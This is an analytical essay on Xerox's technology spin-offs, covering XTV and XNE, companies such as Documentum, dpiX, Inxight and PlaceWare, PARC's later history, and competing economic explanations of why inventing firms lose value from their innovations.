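In August 1991 Xerox created a software division called XSoft, which competed directly with Documentum. Paul Allaire, Xerox's president, said bringing document software and its marketing together would help the company respond to customers more quickly. Chesbrough reports that XSoft's financial results were very small compared with Documentum's. By 1995 it had sold many of its businesses, and others later became XNE companies.

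XSoft and Documentum offer one of the closest comparisons in the history of Xerox's spin-offs. They had the same parent, sold to the same market in the same years, and drew on Xerox's long experience with documents. If that experience and Xerox's good name with large companies had been enough for success, XSoft should have done well too.

But XSoft differed from Documentum in more than its business model. IndustryWeek's *Divide and Conquer* (2004) describes a Xerox software division, apparently XSoft, in which one group of managers ran 14 products and sold them all through one channel. Documentum had a single product and more than a year's head start, and its staff held options that would make them rich if it succeeded. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between the two. Because they occurred together, the comparison favours the XTV arrangement as a whole but doesn't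 show which part of it mattered.

### Why Xerox closed a profitable fund

Xerox ended XTV in 1996, well before its ten years were up. Executives at XNE, which replaced it, gave several reasons. *Putting Ideas to Work*, in strategy+business, describes the fund as a financial success that did little to move research from Xerox's laboratories to the market. Andrew Garman of XNE said that venture capitalists arrive late, want to start selling within six months, and care more about managers than about developing technology. They could therefore do little for a researcher who had an interesting result but no product.

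Colin O'Brien, XNE's chief executive, told IndustryWeek that XTV's companies had tried to get as far from Xerox's bureaucracy as possible. The rest of Xerox then lost interest in them, and the close contact that might have revealed new opportunities disappeared. He also complained that XTV had backed technology from outside Xerox.

That last complaint is odd, since Xerox set up XTV to exploit its own research. But Documentum may show what he had in mind, as it had outside founders and used none of PARC's old document-management code. Garman's point about timing is stronger in general, though Documentum is again an awkward example because its founders began without a product and XTV paid for about six years of work before the company went public.

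Xerox probably had less respectable reasons for closing the fund too. Three people separately made the same accusation against XTV to Chesbrough, off the record, and he thought the closure was hard to understand without such feelings. Office politics had also played some part in the fund's creation. William Spencer, a former head of PARC, regarded it as partly a consolation prize for Adams, whom Xerox had passed over for promotion. By 1996 Adams and his two partners were due at least $44 million. Gompers and Lerner note that large companies often avoid sharing profits with their venture managers because they fear having to make such large payments, and some of Xerox's managers may well have resented these.

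If Xerox closed the fund because of the partners' pay, that was an expensive solution, since on the lower estimate Xerox made about four dollars for every dollar it owed them. But the executives who had to explain those payments to colleagues on ordinary salaries did not personally receive Xerox's share.

### XNE and three companies from 1996

XNE kept its ventures much closer to Xerox.

| | XTV | XNE |
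|---|---|---|
| Source of money | A fixed fund of $30 million | Xerox's annual budget |
| Control | Three partners, who could spend $2 million at a time | A board at headquarters, under the chief financial officer |
| Xerox's share of a venture | 80% at first, then 20–50% | Usually 80%, and at least 51% |
| Outside investors | Wanted | Not sought |
| Reward for running the programme | 20% of the gains | Similar to pay in an ordinary division |

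XNE's staff gave up their Xerox pensions and profit sharing for options in their new company, and managers could own up to 20% of it. Each venture paid XNE 1% of its sales and in return could use Xerox's personnel, publicity and international marketing staff. If a venture suited Xerox's main business, Xerox could buy back the employees' shares and absorb it.

*Profiting from Innovation*, a set of teaching slides by GarciaTello, Nordberg and Sonnett on one XNE company, says XNE was also meant to put pressure on Xerox's regular divisions, which liked to let the laboratories keep paying for a technology for as long as possible. A division that hesitated too long might now lose the technology to a new company.

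XNE's terms resembled those of Thermo Electron, an American manufacturer that had floated more than 20 subsidiaries and kept about 80% of each. Chesbrough points out that a Thermo Electron subsidiary had to be large and healthy enough for the stock market. Nearly all of XNE's companies were years away from that, so they had a controlling parent but no outside shareholders to judge their performance.

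dpiX, which left PARC in March 1996, illustrates the drawbacks of this. It made flat panels of very small transistors on glass, which could be used as sharp displays for military aircraft or as sensors to replace X-ray film. Its president, Malcolm Thompson, came from PARC and could form alliances without asking headquarters. One partner, Planar Systems, adapted dpiX's panels for cockpits.

Planar Systems' *Amendment No. 1 to Form 8-K* (1999) contains dpiX's accounts. Revenue grew from $8.5 million in 1997 to $11.7 million in 1998, but the annual loss grew from $17.3 million to $18.3 million. The company sold all its products for less than they cost to make. In 1998 it spent $1.54 on production and contract work for every dollar of revenue, up from $1.45 the year before, so growth was not bringing these costs below revenue. By June 1999 it had lost $73 million since it began, more than twice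 the size of the XTV fund.

That spring Xerox announced that it would close dpiX unless it found a buyer. Three of dpiX's customers then bought 80.1% of it to protect their supplies, as Diagnostic Imaging's *DpiX gets new lease on life with purchase by consortium* reports, and Xerox kept the other 19.9%. The buyers were Planar, Varian Medical Systems and Trixell, a venture owned by Philips, Siemens and Thomson-CSF.

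dpiX's losses are hard to blame on the copier business model. The company sold components to other manufacturers and worked with partners, much as 3Com and Adobe had done. Its panels were expensive to produce, and hospitals were slow to buy digital X-ray machines. Another American supplier of similar panels shut down in late 1998. XNE's rules may still have made the losses larger for Xerox. An outside investor might have refused to put in more money after 1997, and the customers who bought the company in 1999 might have shared the cost earlier if Xerox had offered them a stake.

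Inxight was more like Adobe. It grew out of XSoft and sold two kinds of software that PARC had been developing for about twenty years. One displayed thousands of linked items as a tree, enlarging the branches in use and shrinking the others towards the edge of the screen. The other analysed language, so that a search for "buying" could also find "bought". Inxight planned to supply both to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle as components for their own programs.

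Inxight's president, Mohan Trikha, expected revenue to grow from $0.8 million in 1996 to $46.8 million in 2000. GarciaTello and colleagues report that the company met its targets for 1997 but missed them in 1998. Its components needed a lot of custom software to work in each customer's products. Trikha resigned at the end of 1998, and a new chief executive from outside Xerox switched the business to services.

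Adobe had avoided this trouble because PostScript was a published standard, so other companies could write programs for it without Adobe's help. Inxight had no such standard. It had chosen a business model that had worked very well for an earlier spin-off but did not suit its own technology. This supports Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's view that a new company has to search for a model that fits.

Inxight did survive. By 2007 it had more than 120 employees and, contrary to XNE's original policy, several outside investors alongside Xerox. SiliconTap's *Business Objects Buys Inxight Software* puts its 2006 revenue at over $25 million, a little more than half of what Trikha had hoped to reach six years earlier.

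PlaceWare also started in 1996 with technology from PARC. It let companies hold online meetings and presentations for anywhere from a handful of people to thousands. When Microsoft announced that it would buy PlaceWare, it said the company had more than 3,100 customers (Microsoft, 2003). Microsoft paid $202 million for it in April 2003, according to Microsoft's *Note 18-Acquisitions*.

PlaceWare's success bears on whether anybody wanted the LiveBoard. Both products helped people in different places work together, but PlaceWare's customers needed only the web browsers and telephones they already had, not a pair of expensive boards. There was clearly demand for remote meetings at the right price. But PlaceWare sold most of its services after the web had spread through offices, and people in 1994 may have had less use for such meetings at any price. PlaceWare also lacked the LiveBoard's distinctive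 feature, a large screen to write on, which its customers may never have wanted.

Garman said in about 1998 that venture capitalists had a 50% failure rate and that XNE should do a lot better. The early results gave little reason for such confidence. Inxight was on its second business model, and dpiX had been sold cheaply enough for its own customers to rescue it. However, these results came from a few young companies, and XTV had also closed some of its ventures.

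### PARC after XNE

In December 2001, Xerox announced that PARC would become a separate company and look for other sponsors. In the Los Angeles Times article *Xerox to Spin Off Research Center*, David Farber, a professor who had worked on computer technology for Xerox, said that every attempt to run a laboratory for several companies had failed. PARC became a wholly owned subsidiary of Xerox in 2002.

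PARC then had to find its own business model. An insider's account in Management Innovation eXchange's *Innovation as a Business* says that PARC first tried to live on patent royalties, as a foundation lives on its endowment. This failed because buyers were unpredictable and a patent often became valuable only years after PARC received it.

In 2006 PARC began selling research to companies and government agencies. It met its yearly financial targets, but its income rose and fell sharply, and most commercial clients did not want to pay high prices for technology that might not work. From 2009 PARC showed clients simple prototypes before spending much on development. It later gave programme managers revenue targets, while keeping about a quarter of its work free for new areas. Many researchers disliked the changes and left.

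PARC's researchers had invented a way to separate particles from water and assumed that clients would pay for the clean water. Under the new approach, they talked to possible partners and learned that the concentrated dirt was worth more. A wastewater plant could turn it into methane for energy, and the California Energy Commission gave PARC $1 million to develop the idea. Shao and Newton had learned about Documentum's market in much the same way, by visiting customers before they designed the product.

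According to the insider's account, PARC closed 50% more of its deals after these changes and took less than half as long to close them. The account does not give the underlying numbers, and its author was describing his own employer's success. Still, PARC kept going with several sponsors for two decades, longer than Farber expected.

By 2021 Xerox wanted the laboratory to create businesses again. Xerox's *Innovation Spotlight Report* (2021) calls PARC a "venture studio", where researchers would pass promising technologies to teams that developed products and ran internal start-ups. One of the first was Eloque, a joint venture with the government of Victoria, Australia, that used PARC's optical sensors to monitor ageing bridges.

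Xerox also announced a new venture fund, Xerox Ventures, with $250 million. XTV had spent its $30 million on technologies from Xerox's own laboratories, many of which did not fit the company's plans. Keypoint Intelligence explains that the new fund was to invest in start-ups and growing companies in fields Xerox had already chosen. Mawson, who runs the trade publication Global Venturing, recalled that XTV had earned high returns and had reportedly ended for political reasons. He wondered whether Xerox's management had learned from that experience.

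In April 2023 Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute in nearby Menlo Park. Xerox Ventures ended in 2024.

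## What the thirty-five spin-offs show together

The six ventures that Chesbrough and Rosenbloom studied in detail seem to fit their explanation very well. The four that did well had business models unlike Xerox's by the time they succeeded. The other two, Metaphor and LiveWorks, kept Xerox's model for most or all of their lives and did badly.

| Venture | First business model | Later business model | What prompted the change | Outcome |
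|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Network products for minicomputers, with its own sales force planned | Cheap cards and servers for IBM PCs, sold by other firms | The IBM PC, a shortage of money and a directory of sellers | Went public in 1984 at $80 million |
| Adobe | Complete publishing systems | Software and fonts licensed to manufacturers | Requests from Gordon Bell and Steve Jobs | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
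| SynOptics | Complete fibre-optic networks, including installation | Hubs for wires already in the building, sold by resellers | Experiments with copper wire | Sales of $388 million in 1992 |
| Metaphor | Complete systems sold by its own staff | The same for six years, then software for other firms' computers | An agreement with IBM | Sold in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Expensive whiteboards sold by Xerox's staff | Much the same | Little change; it considered licensing just before it closed | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |
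| Documentum | Software for customers' existing computers, sold largely by Xerox's staff | The same, with its own sales channels added | Its founders visited customers before the company started | Went public in 1996 at about $323 million |

Two failures can fall among six companies in fifteen ways (6 × 5 ÷ 2), so by chance alone both would fall on the two ventures that kept Xerox's model one time in fifteen. That would be modest evidence if Chesbrough and Rosenbloom had picked the six companies at random, but they already knew how each one had turned out.

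### How the authors picked the six

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six for variety, not as a representative sample. They also considered only inventions with no obvious path to market inside Xerox, which ruled out the laser printer. They call their conclusions hypotheses that need further testing.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of overclaiming, but the comparison still lacks two kinds of company: ventures that tried a new model and failed, and ventures that kept Xerox's model and prospered. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom acknowledge that Xerox had some of the first kind, and Inxight, which copied Adobe's approach and missed its sales targets, came close to being one. Finding several of the second kind among the other twenty-nine spin-offs would weaken the theory more, because a new model would then look unnecessary.

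How well the pattern holds also depends on what counts as a new model. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom combine the idea that a successful venture's model differs from its parent's with the idea that the venture finds this model by revising its first one. Adobe and SynOptics fit both ideas. Documentum fits the first only in part, because it relied heavily on Xerox's salespeople, and doesn't fit the second, because its founders settled most of their model before they started. Metaphor revised its model, but late.

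If we count only changes made after founding, four of the six companies changed their business models (3Com, Adobe, SynOptics and Metaphor), and three of those did well. Of the two that changed little, Documentum did well and LiveWorks failed. With so few companies, that difference is too small to show a pattern. The six cases are therefore stronger evidence that Xerox's model suited these technologies badly than that revising a model leads to success.

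### What Xerox turned down

The business-model explanation also holds that Xerox's managers passed over good opportunities because those opportunities did not look like the copier business. The six cases contain surprisingly few examples of this.

SynOptics is the clearest case of Xerox turning down an idea that became a large business. Its founders offered Xerox's divisions a way to run Ethernet over telephone wires, and the divisions declined. Robert Adams refused to publish Interpress, the forerunner of Adobe's printing software, but he never had a chance to reject the idea of licensing such software to other manufacturers, because nobody had thought of it yet.

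Metaphor is evidence against the business-model explanation, because Xerox's venture investment staff turned down Metaphor's founders even though their plan was much closer to Xerox's own business than 3Com's or Adobe's eventual models were. Xerox licensed Ethernet to Robert Metcalfe, and there is no sign that anyone asked it to sell cheap network cards for other companies' PCs. Xerox also paid to set up both LiveWorks and Documentum.

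For 3Com and SynOptics, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom mostly infer what Xerox would have done. The thin record is partly excusable under their theory, because managers never formally reject options that a dominant logic keeps out of their minds. But the record would look the same if nobody had yet had the idea, as seems to have been true of Adobe's licensing business in 1982. Internal plans might help distinguish the two explanations, especially if they showed managers considering a different business model for one technology but not for another.

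### Five research centres and twenty years

The thirty-five companies in Chesbrough's survey came from Xerox's whole group of research centres, not just PARC, although all six of the detailed cases used PARC technology. Xerox opened its first centre in Webster, New York, in 1960, ten years before PARC. It later added centres in Mississauga, Ontario, in 1974; Cambridge, England, in 1986; and Grenoble, France, in 1993.

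Chesbrough notes that the two best-known books on the subject, *Fumbling the Future* and Michael Hiltzik's *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), both stop in 1983 and leave out spin-offs from the other centres. They don't cover SynOptics, Documentum or Xerox's venture fund, which all came later. Venture capital was very small when Metcalfe left in 1979. Its growth gave later researchers more ways to leave, which made it harder for Xerox to keep them.

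Most of the thirty-five spin-offs probably date from the later years. XTV had formed 14 companies after about three years, and strategy+business counted ten under its successor, XNE. If nearly all of these met Chesbrough's definition and none was counted twice, they make up about two-thirds of the total (24 of 35). Xerox initially held about 80% of the shares in most of them. The typical Xerox spin-off may therefore have been a company that Xerox planned and mostly owned, rather than a frustrated inventor's start-up like 3Com.

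### Owners, directors and chief executives

Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, looked for patterns across all thirty-five. He compared each company's later financial performance with three facts about how it was owned and run:

- The larger Xerox's initial shareholding, the worse the company tended to perform.
- The larger the share of board seats held by venture capitalists, the better it tended to perform.
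- Companies whose chief executive came from inside Xerox tended to perform worse.

Chesbrough attributes the poor results to how Xerox managed the companies in which it held large stakes, not to the shareholding itself. His interviews suggested that Xerox's practices kept these companies looking for opportunities close to its existing business, while companies under outside investors looked more widely.

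Documentum and LiveWorks both began with Xerox as the main owner. Documentum had outside founders who spent months with customers, while LiveWorks had a manager from Xerox and sold its first boards to other parts of Xerox. If Chesbrough is right, Xerox could have kept its shares and gotten better results by interfering less.

This agrees with Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's view that venture capitalists often think of an investment as a bet on a business model. These investors give founders a strong financial reason to look for a better model, and force a change when the existing one clearly isn't working. A researcher with a secure job in a large company may see little reason to look for a better model.

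Venture capitalists played a smaller part in the detailed cases than this would suggest. 3Com's investors brought in Bill Krause, who pushed to cut the cost of a connection. But potential customers led Adobe to switch to licensing, and a laboratory result changed SynOptics's plans. Metaphor's investors let it keep selling complete systems for six years. In these four companies, customers, technical results and the arrival of the IBM PC mattered at least as much as their boards.

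### Why thirty-five companies cannot settle the cause

Thirty-five companies is a small sample for this kind of study. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a sample this size, the usual statistical test can distinguish a correlation from chance only if it is stronger than about 0.33 in either direction, so it could miss weaker links that are real.

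Even a strong correlation between Xerox's shareholding and performance would be an imprecise estimate. If it were −0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to −0.7, so Xerox's stake might hardly matter or might matter more than almost any other factor.

A larger problem is that investors choose their companies. Venture capitalists try to back the most promising ones, which would probably do better than the rest even if their directors gave no advice. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 15 of the thirty-five ventures are promising and have a 60% chance of success, while the other 20 are weak and have a 10% chance. Venture capitalists back 12 of the promising ones and 4 of the weak ones.

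| | Promising ventures | Weak ventures | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With venture capitalists | 12 | 4 | 7.6 | 48% |
| Without them | 3 | 16 | 3.4 | 18% |

In this example, the companies backed by venture capitalists succeed more than two and a half times as often, even though the investors only chose which companies to fund. Real investors probably both choose well and help the companies, but comparing success rates cannot show how much each contributes.

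Xerox's own choices cause a similar difficulty. By 1996 it was keeping the ventures that fitted its strategy, and XNE did not look for outside investors. A venture could therefore have a large Xerox stake, no venture capitalists on its board and a chief executive from PARC because outsiders found its field unattractive. dpiX had the Xerox ownership and the PARC chief executive, but its main problem was that its panels cost more to make than customers would pay.

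Age matters too. 3Com had been in business for almost twenty years when Chesbrough's count ended in 1998. The companies XNE had set up were at most about two years old, and their combined sales were tiny compared with Xerox's. A statistical model can adjust for a company's age, but most of the young companies also had Xerox as their main owner, so it would have few young independent companies to compare them with.

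The finding about chief executives needs care, because people from PARC founded and led both Adobe and SynOptics. They knew the technology extremely well, and in Adobe's case their contacts from Xerox helped bring in Apple. Outsiders can still have done better on average across the thirty-five companies, but experience at Xerox did not prevent these founders from finding a new business model. It may have been more of a handicap when the executive still depended on Xerox for money and salespeople.

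The interviews are Chesbrough's best evidence for his claim about searching, but he held many of them in 1998 and 1999, when everyone knew which companies had succeeded. That knowledge could easily have led founders of successful companies to remember a wide search and founders of failed ones to remember interference from headquarters. Chesbrough tried to limit this bias by using public records from the time to prompt people's memories, but he acknowledges that some remains.

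### How many succeeded

At least seven of the thirty-five companies, or one in five, went public: 3Com, Adobe, SynOptics, Documentum, SDL, Komag and Document Sciences, another XTV venture. That is a good record for research that Xerox often did not want, though not all seven necessarily stayed successful.

SDL and Komag are less famous than the others, probably because they sold components that few office workers saw. Komag made the coated disks inside hard drives, and SDL made laser diodes. Donald Scifres, who developed most of SDL's techniques, held 66 patents, 30 of them related to laser diodes. By his account, Spectra Physics invested $3 million more in SDL and therefore owned a larger part of it than Xerox did. SDL and Komag both sold to other manufacturers, which gives some further support to the idea that PARC's inventions often did better as parts than as complete systems.

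Failures are harder to count because the total depends on whether failure means losing money or not reaching users. LiveWorks closed, and so did two of XTV's first 14 companies. Metaphor lost money for its investors but gave its customers a useful product for years. dpiX lost money every year, but its customers bought the company because they still needed its panels. An investor would call Metaphor and dpiX failures, even though their technology reached users. Reaching users is the better test for an argument about latent value, but Chesbrough measured financial performance, which is closer to the investor's view.

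### What the companies were worth, and when

On 20 June 2000, Xerox had a market value of roughly $13 billion, 3Com $17 billion and Adobe more than $15 billion. The two spin-offs, whose founders had left Xerox, were together worth about two and a half times as much as Xerox. But technology share prices were still close to their record high, and a good part of 3Com's value had nothing to do with Xerox.

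3Com acquired Palm, a maker of handheld electronic organisers, by buying U.S. Robotics, not from PARC. Palm's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading in March 2000, giving the company a market value of $53 billion, and 3Com still owned 94% of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm’s Shares Rocket 150% in Trading Debut*. Internet News' *Got Palm?* valued 3Com itself at $28 billion.

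These prices were inconsistent. 3Com's stake in Palm was worth about $50 billion (0.94 × $53 billion), so investors were valuing everything else 3Com owned, including its Ethernet business, at minus $22 billion. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, use 3Com and Palm as a prominent example of mispricing. They explain that obstacles to short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) kept traders from correcting it.

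In June, 3Com was worth $17 billion and had not yet distributed its Palm shares to its own shareholders. Those shares alone would have been worth $17 billion if Palm had been valued at only $18 billion, about a third of its value on the first day of trading. The June figure is therefore almost useless as a measure of what Ethernet was worth. After 3Com parted with Palm, 3Com's chief executive complained that a low share price made it harder to buy other companies, according to Computerworld's *3Com may incite acquisition fever*. Hewlett-Packard bought 3Com for about $2.7 billion in 2010.

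The comparison holds without 3Com, because Adobe alone was worth more than Xerox in June 2000. SDL was soon valued above them all. In July 2000 the optical equipment company JDS Uniphase agreed to buy it for about $41 billion, more than three times Xerox's value a month earlier, but JDS Uniphase was paying in its own shares, which fell steeply before the purchase closed.

Adobe's lead lasted. In late 2021 it was worth more than $300 billion, and Xerox less than $5 billion. But by then Adobe earned its money from many products that its founders had never worked on at PARC, and its staff and shareholders had put in decades of further work and investment. Nobody can separate the value this added from the value Xerox lost in 1982.

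If Xerox had owned 10% of both 3Com and Adobe in June 2000, the shares would have been worth about $3.2 billion, a quarter of Xerox's value. It could have held them without running either business or changing how it sold copiers. But it would have had to take shares in many new companies, because it could not have known which two to choose. In a passage from his book *Open Innovation*, quoted in Digital Tonto's *We need to rethink the myth of Macintosh and Xerox PARC*, Chesbrough says the departing companies looked "more like ugly ducklings than elegant swans" and that much of their success was unforeseeable.

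Such figures also leave out what Xerox kept. *Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2003) says that former employees and licensees such as Apple captured the vast bulk of the value of PARC's inventions, but its list of inventions includes laser printing, which Xerox kept and profited from.

### Is a good business model just one that succeeded?

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest only that revising its first business model gives a company more chances to find a way to earn money from its technology, and that this may contribute to success. They warn against the circular reasoning of judging a model by whether the company succeeded. If Adobe had failed, for example, people might now say that it should have sold complete systems.

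The narrower claim is not circular, because an observer could count how many times a company revised its business model without knowing how the company fared. Early business plans, price lists and contracts would show when the company changed its customers, its product or its way of charging.

A company that survives longer has more time to change, so successful companies could have more revisions simply because they lasted. But survival time does not explain the difference among the six. Adobe moved to licensing in about a year and 3Com took about three, while LiveWorks had five years to change and Metaphor had nine.

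Companies can also revise their business models because they are in trouble. Inxight switched to services after it missed its targets, and Metaphor changed its prices after its investors had lost money. A simple count of revisions across all thirty-five companies might therefore show that the weakest ones changed their models most. A fairer test would count only changes made before a company ran short of money or customers.

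Chesbrough's later study avoids the circularity in a different way, since anyone can check who sat on a board without judging whether the company's business model was good. But the study measures ownership and management, and relies on interviews for the claim that outside investors led companies to search more widely. A test of the business-model explanation itself would have to judge how closely the first written plan of each of the thirty-five companies resembled Xerox's copier business, and record any changes over the next two or three years. The judges would also have to work without seeing the companies' names, since anyone who recognised Adobe would already know how it turned out.

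## Rival explanations and evidence from other companies

Several other explanations fit parts of the Xerox story as well as the business-model explanation does. Some draw on evidence from hundreds or thousands of companies. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Why the inventing company loses out | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Managers judge an invention by how the company already earns money | Inventions that need a different way of earning money struggle inside the company, even if its present customers want them |
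| Complementary assets | Other firms own the factories, sales force or service staff that the product needs | Once an industry has settled on a design that is easy to copy, the owners of those assets make the money |
| Disagreement | Managers misjudge an expert's idea | Departures rise after a takeover or a change of chief executive, and the new company may have the same business model as the old one |
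| Reward | The company cannot promise an inventor a fair share of the profit | Inventors keep their best ideas to themselves until they leave |
| Existing customers | Managers spend money on what their best customers ask for | Inventions that those customers want get support, even if they need a new business model |
| Training | Staff learn how to start companies and meet people who can help | Young companies backed by venture capital produce more founders than large, old ones |

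### Complementary assets

Being first to sell an invention is often not enough to profit from it. The economist David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the example of the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that also made records, films and electronics. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost its lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the scanner business.

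Teece's explanation, first published in 1986, starts with how easily rivals can copy an invention. If a patent or trade secret keeps them out, the inventor has time to correct a poor design and find factories and salespeople. If copying is easy, timing matters more. Companies first compete to find the design that customers prefer. Once the market settles on one, they compete on price, and those with efficient production, distribution and service have the advantage. An inventor can find general-purpose equipment almost anywhere, but assets that suit only one kind of product are much harder to obtain on good terms.

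This theory explains a good deal about the spin-offs. Adobe kept its method of drawing letters secret, so it could safely rely on printer makers for factories and salespeople. SynOptics had weaker protection and soon lost much of the hub market to competitors. 3Com's rivals could build to the same Ethernet standard, but 3Com needed only computer shops and resellers to reach its customers, and these sold products from many manufacturers.

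The Star workstation is harder to explain. Teece lists Xerox among the innovators that lost out, because Apple succeeded with a Macintosh that used many of Xerox's ideas. But under a simple version of the theory, Xerox should have had the advantage, because it already had a large sales force and service organisation. Teece adds that such assets matter little until a standard design emerges, and that before then a company has to stay close to its users and let the design change. The Star's designers made a similar criticism of themselves, admitting that they had paid too little attention to cheap personal computers.

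The assets an invention needs also depend on the business model. Xerox's salespeople helped Documentum sell software to large companies, but they would have been little use for selling a $1,000 product. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) acknowledged that his 1986 paper had "ducked" the question of why inventions so often fail to reach the market, and had dealt with how companies divide the profits from an invention that is already commercially viable. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom focused mainly on the question he had left out.

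### Disagreement and reward

In many innovative industries, people from existing firms in the same industry start a fifth or more of new companies. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, argue that many of these founders leave because they cannot convince their managers.

In their model, a company's strategy is a point on a scale, such as how small to make a laser. Nobody knows the best point, and the loss from missing it grows with the square of the distance. Each manager has some influence over the choice, and one has better information than the others realise.

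Suppose this expert thinks the best point is 6, while the other four managers think it is 2. If the expert has 20% of the influence, the company chooses 2.8 (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2). In the expert's view, that choice is off by 3.2 and loses the company about 10 units of value (3.2²). With 40% of the influence, the choice would be 3.6 and the expert would put the loss at about 6 units (2.4²). If starting a new company costs 8 units, the expert would leave if given 20% of the influence but stay if given 40%.

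A takeover or a new chief executive can therefore drive experts out just by reducing their influence. Klepper and Thompson report that spin-offs became more common around takeovers by outsiders in the car, biotechnology, laser and semiconductor industries. In most of the industries they reviewed, better companies also produced more spin-offs, and more successful ones.

Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker founded in 1957, produced 24 spin-offs. It co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip. But its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not recognise the full potential of these circuits, and two groups left in 1961 to form Amelco and Signetics. Moore left in 1968 to found Intel with Robert Noyce, partly because Fairchild had trouble turning new technology into products. Fairchild was only four years old in 1961, so managers can misjudge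 a promising idea even without decades of success in another business.

Metaphor fits this theory better than it fits the business-model explanation. Its founders left partly because they were losing control of their sales staff, and they then sold computers much as Xerox did. Adobe's founders also left because of a disagreement, over whether to publish Interpress. But the disagreement explains very little about Adobe's success, because the company grew rich from a licensing business that nobody at Xerox had yet thought of.

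Some founders leave a company to continue making an old product. Xerox abandoned helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and several technical employees left to make them at Omnichrome, which they formed in 1982. Thompson and Chen's *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* notes that there have been many such cases. Xerox's managers can hardly have overlooked a product the company was already making, though the lasers may have fit its business model poorly.

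Much of this evidence comes from founders, who may remember their old managers as more short-sighted than they were. Klepper and Thompson also built their model to explain patterns they already knew about, so its good fit is not an independent test.

Other economists think an employee with a good idea may keep quiet and leave because an employer cannot easily promise a fair share of the profit from an idea it has not heard. The founders of Adobe and SynOptics don't fit this explanation, because they argued for their ideas inside Xerox before they left. Pay can still affect whether people stay. Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of production, left for National Semiconductor in 1967, partly because Fairchild's parent company gave him few stock options.

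### Existing customers

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor who studied disk-drive makers, argued that successful companies put their money into what their best customers ask for. A new technology may be cheaper or smaller but at first perform worse on the measures those customers care about, so these companies invest little in it. Other companies sell it to different buyers and improve it until the original customers want it too.

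Klepper and Thompson group his 1993 work with theories in which people throughout a company know about an idea, but the idea is worth less to that company than to a new one. The idea might take sales from existing products, or managers might be poor judges of work outside their main business.

Small Japanese copiers are probably the best example from Xerox's history, since Xerox had concentrated on fast machines for heavy users. The laser printer's success also fits, because large organisations that already used Xerox's copiers wanted it, but the business-model explanation predicts the same result.

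The two explanations differ over products, such as document management, that existing customers want but that require the company to change how it earns money. Xerox had studied its customers' trouble with documents but, according to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, still designed its unreleased software around its own machines.

This case favours the business-model explanation, but not decisively. Customers who complained about their documents were not necessarily asking for document software, and slow product development could also explain why Xerox shipped nothing.

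### Companies that train founders

If large companies tend to block good ideas, they should lose more would-be founders than other companies do. Gompers and colleagues call this the Xerox view. They contrast it with the Fairchild view, in which young companies show their employees how to start a business and introduce them to investors, suppliers and customers.

Their data covered 15,297 founders and early executives of 5,112 start-ups that received venture capital between 1986 and 1999. Where possible, they traced each person's previous employer. They then compared 515 public companies that had produced at least one start-up with 855 that had produced none. All 1,370 had patents in computing and communications or in drugs and medicine. They adjusted for differences such as size, patents, profitability and growth.

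The results favoured the Fairchild view:

- Companies in Silicon Valley produced about 38% more start-ups than similar companies outside the two main centres of venture capital. Those in Massachusetts, the other centre, produced 24% more.
- Companies that had once received venture capital themselves produced 23% more than those that had not.
- Companies with a single line of business produced about 20% more than diversified ones.

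Xerox was still a major source of founders. It produced 29 start-up teams, one more than Intel, and tied for ninth among public companies. But large companies have many people who could leave. Those with more than 100,000 employees produced 4.9 start-ups a year per million employees, compared with 32.7 for companies with 100 employees or fewer.

The 29 teams are not a subset of Chesbrough's 35 companies. Gompers and colleagues counted people who joined new venture-backed companies, whether or not they took technology with them, and left out anyone who moved before 1986, such as the founders of 3Com and Adobe.

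Xerox also partly fit both views. The study used each company's headquarters as its location. Xerox's headquarters were on the East Coast, but PARC was in Silicon Valley. Some Xerox managers, such as Donald Massaro, later of Metaphor, already had the experience and contacts that the Fairchild view emphasises.

Large companies might lose relatively few founders because they are good at developing new ideas themselves. To check this, Gompers and colleagues measured how closely a parent's patents matched the start-up's industry. They weighted each patent class by how common it was in that industry. For example, if a parent had 20 patents, with five in a class weighted at 59.7%, two in a class weighted at 14.9%, and the rest in classes that did not count, its score would be 16.4% ((5 × 59.7% + 2 × 14.9%) ÷ 20).

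Companies outside Silicon Valley and Massachusetts tended to produce start-ups that were more closely related to their own technology. They do not seem to have been keeping their best ideas for themselves, since a company doing so would presumably hold on to those closest to its own work. The researchers also found little convincing evidence that Xerox-type companies were especially likely to lose ideas outside their main business, although larger companies did produce less closely related start-ups.

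That second finding seems to conflict with the business-model explanation, but patents are a poor measure of a business model. SynOptics's hubs were technically similar to Xerox's own networks but needed different customers and sales channels. The study is better evidence about why people leave than about whether their employers mishandled what they took with them. It also cannot distinguish companies that teach people to become founders from those that attract people who already want to be founders.

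### Investments close to the parent's business

Chesbrough's interviews suggested that Xerox hurt its spin-offs by keeping them too close to its existing business. Gompers and Lerner reached what looks like the opposite conclusion after studying 32,364 venture investments made between 1983 and 1994. Corporate funds made 2,032 of these investments, independent funds made 17,067, and banks, individuals and other investors made most of the rest.

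Gompers and Lerner compared each start-up with the lines of business in the corporate parent's annual report. They recorded a strategic fit only if the start-up was directly related to one of those lines. They also checked which start-ups had gone public by spring 1998.

| Investor | Investments in companies that later went public |
|---|---|
| Independent venture funds | 30.6% |
| All corporate funds | 35.1% |
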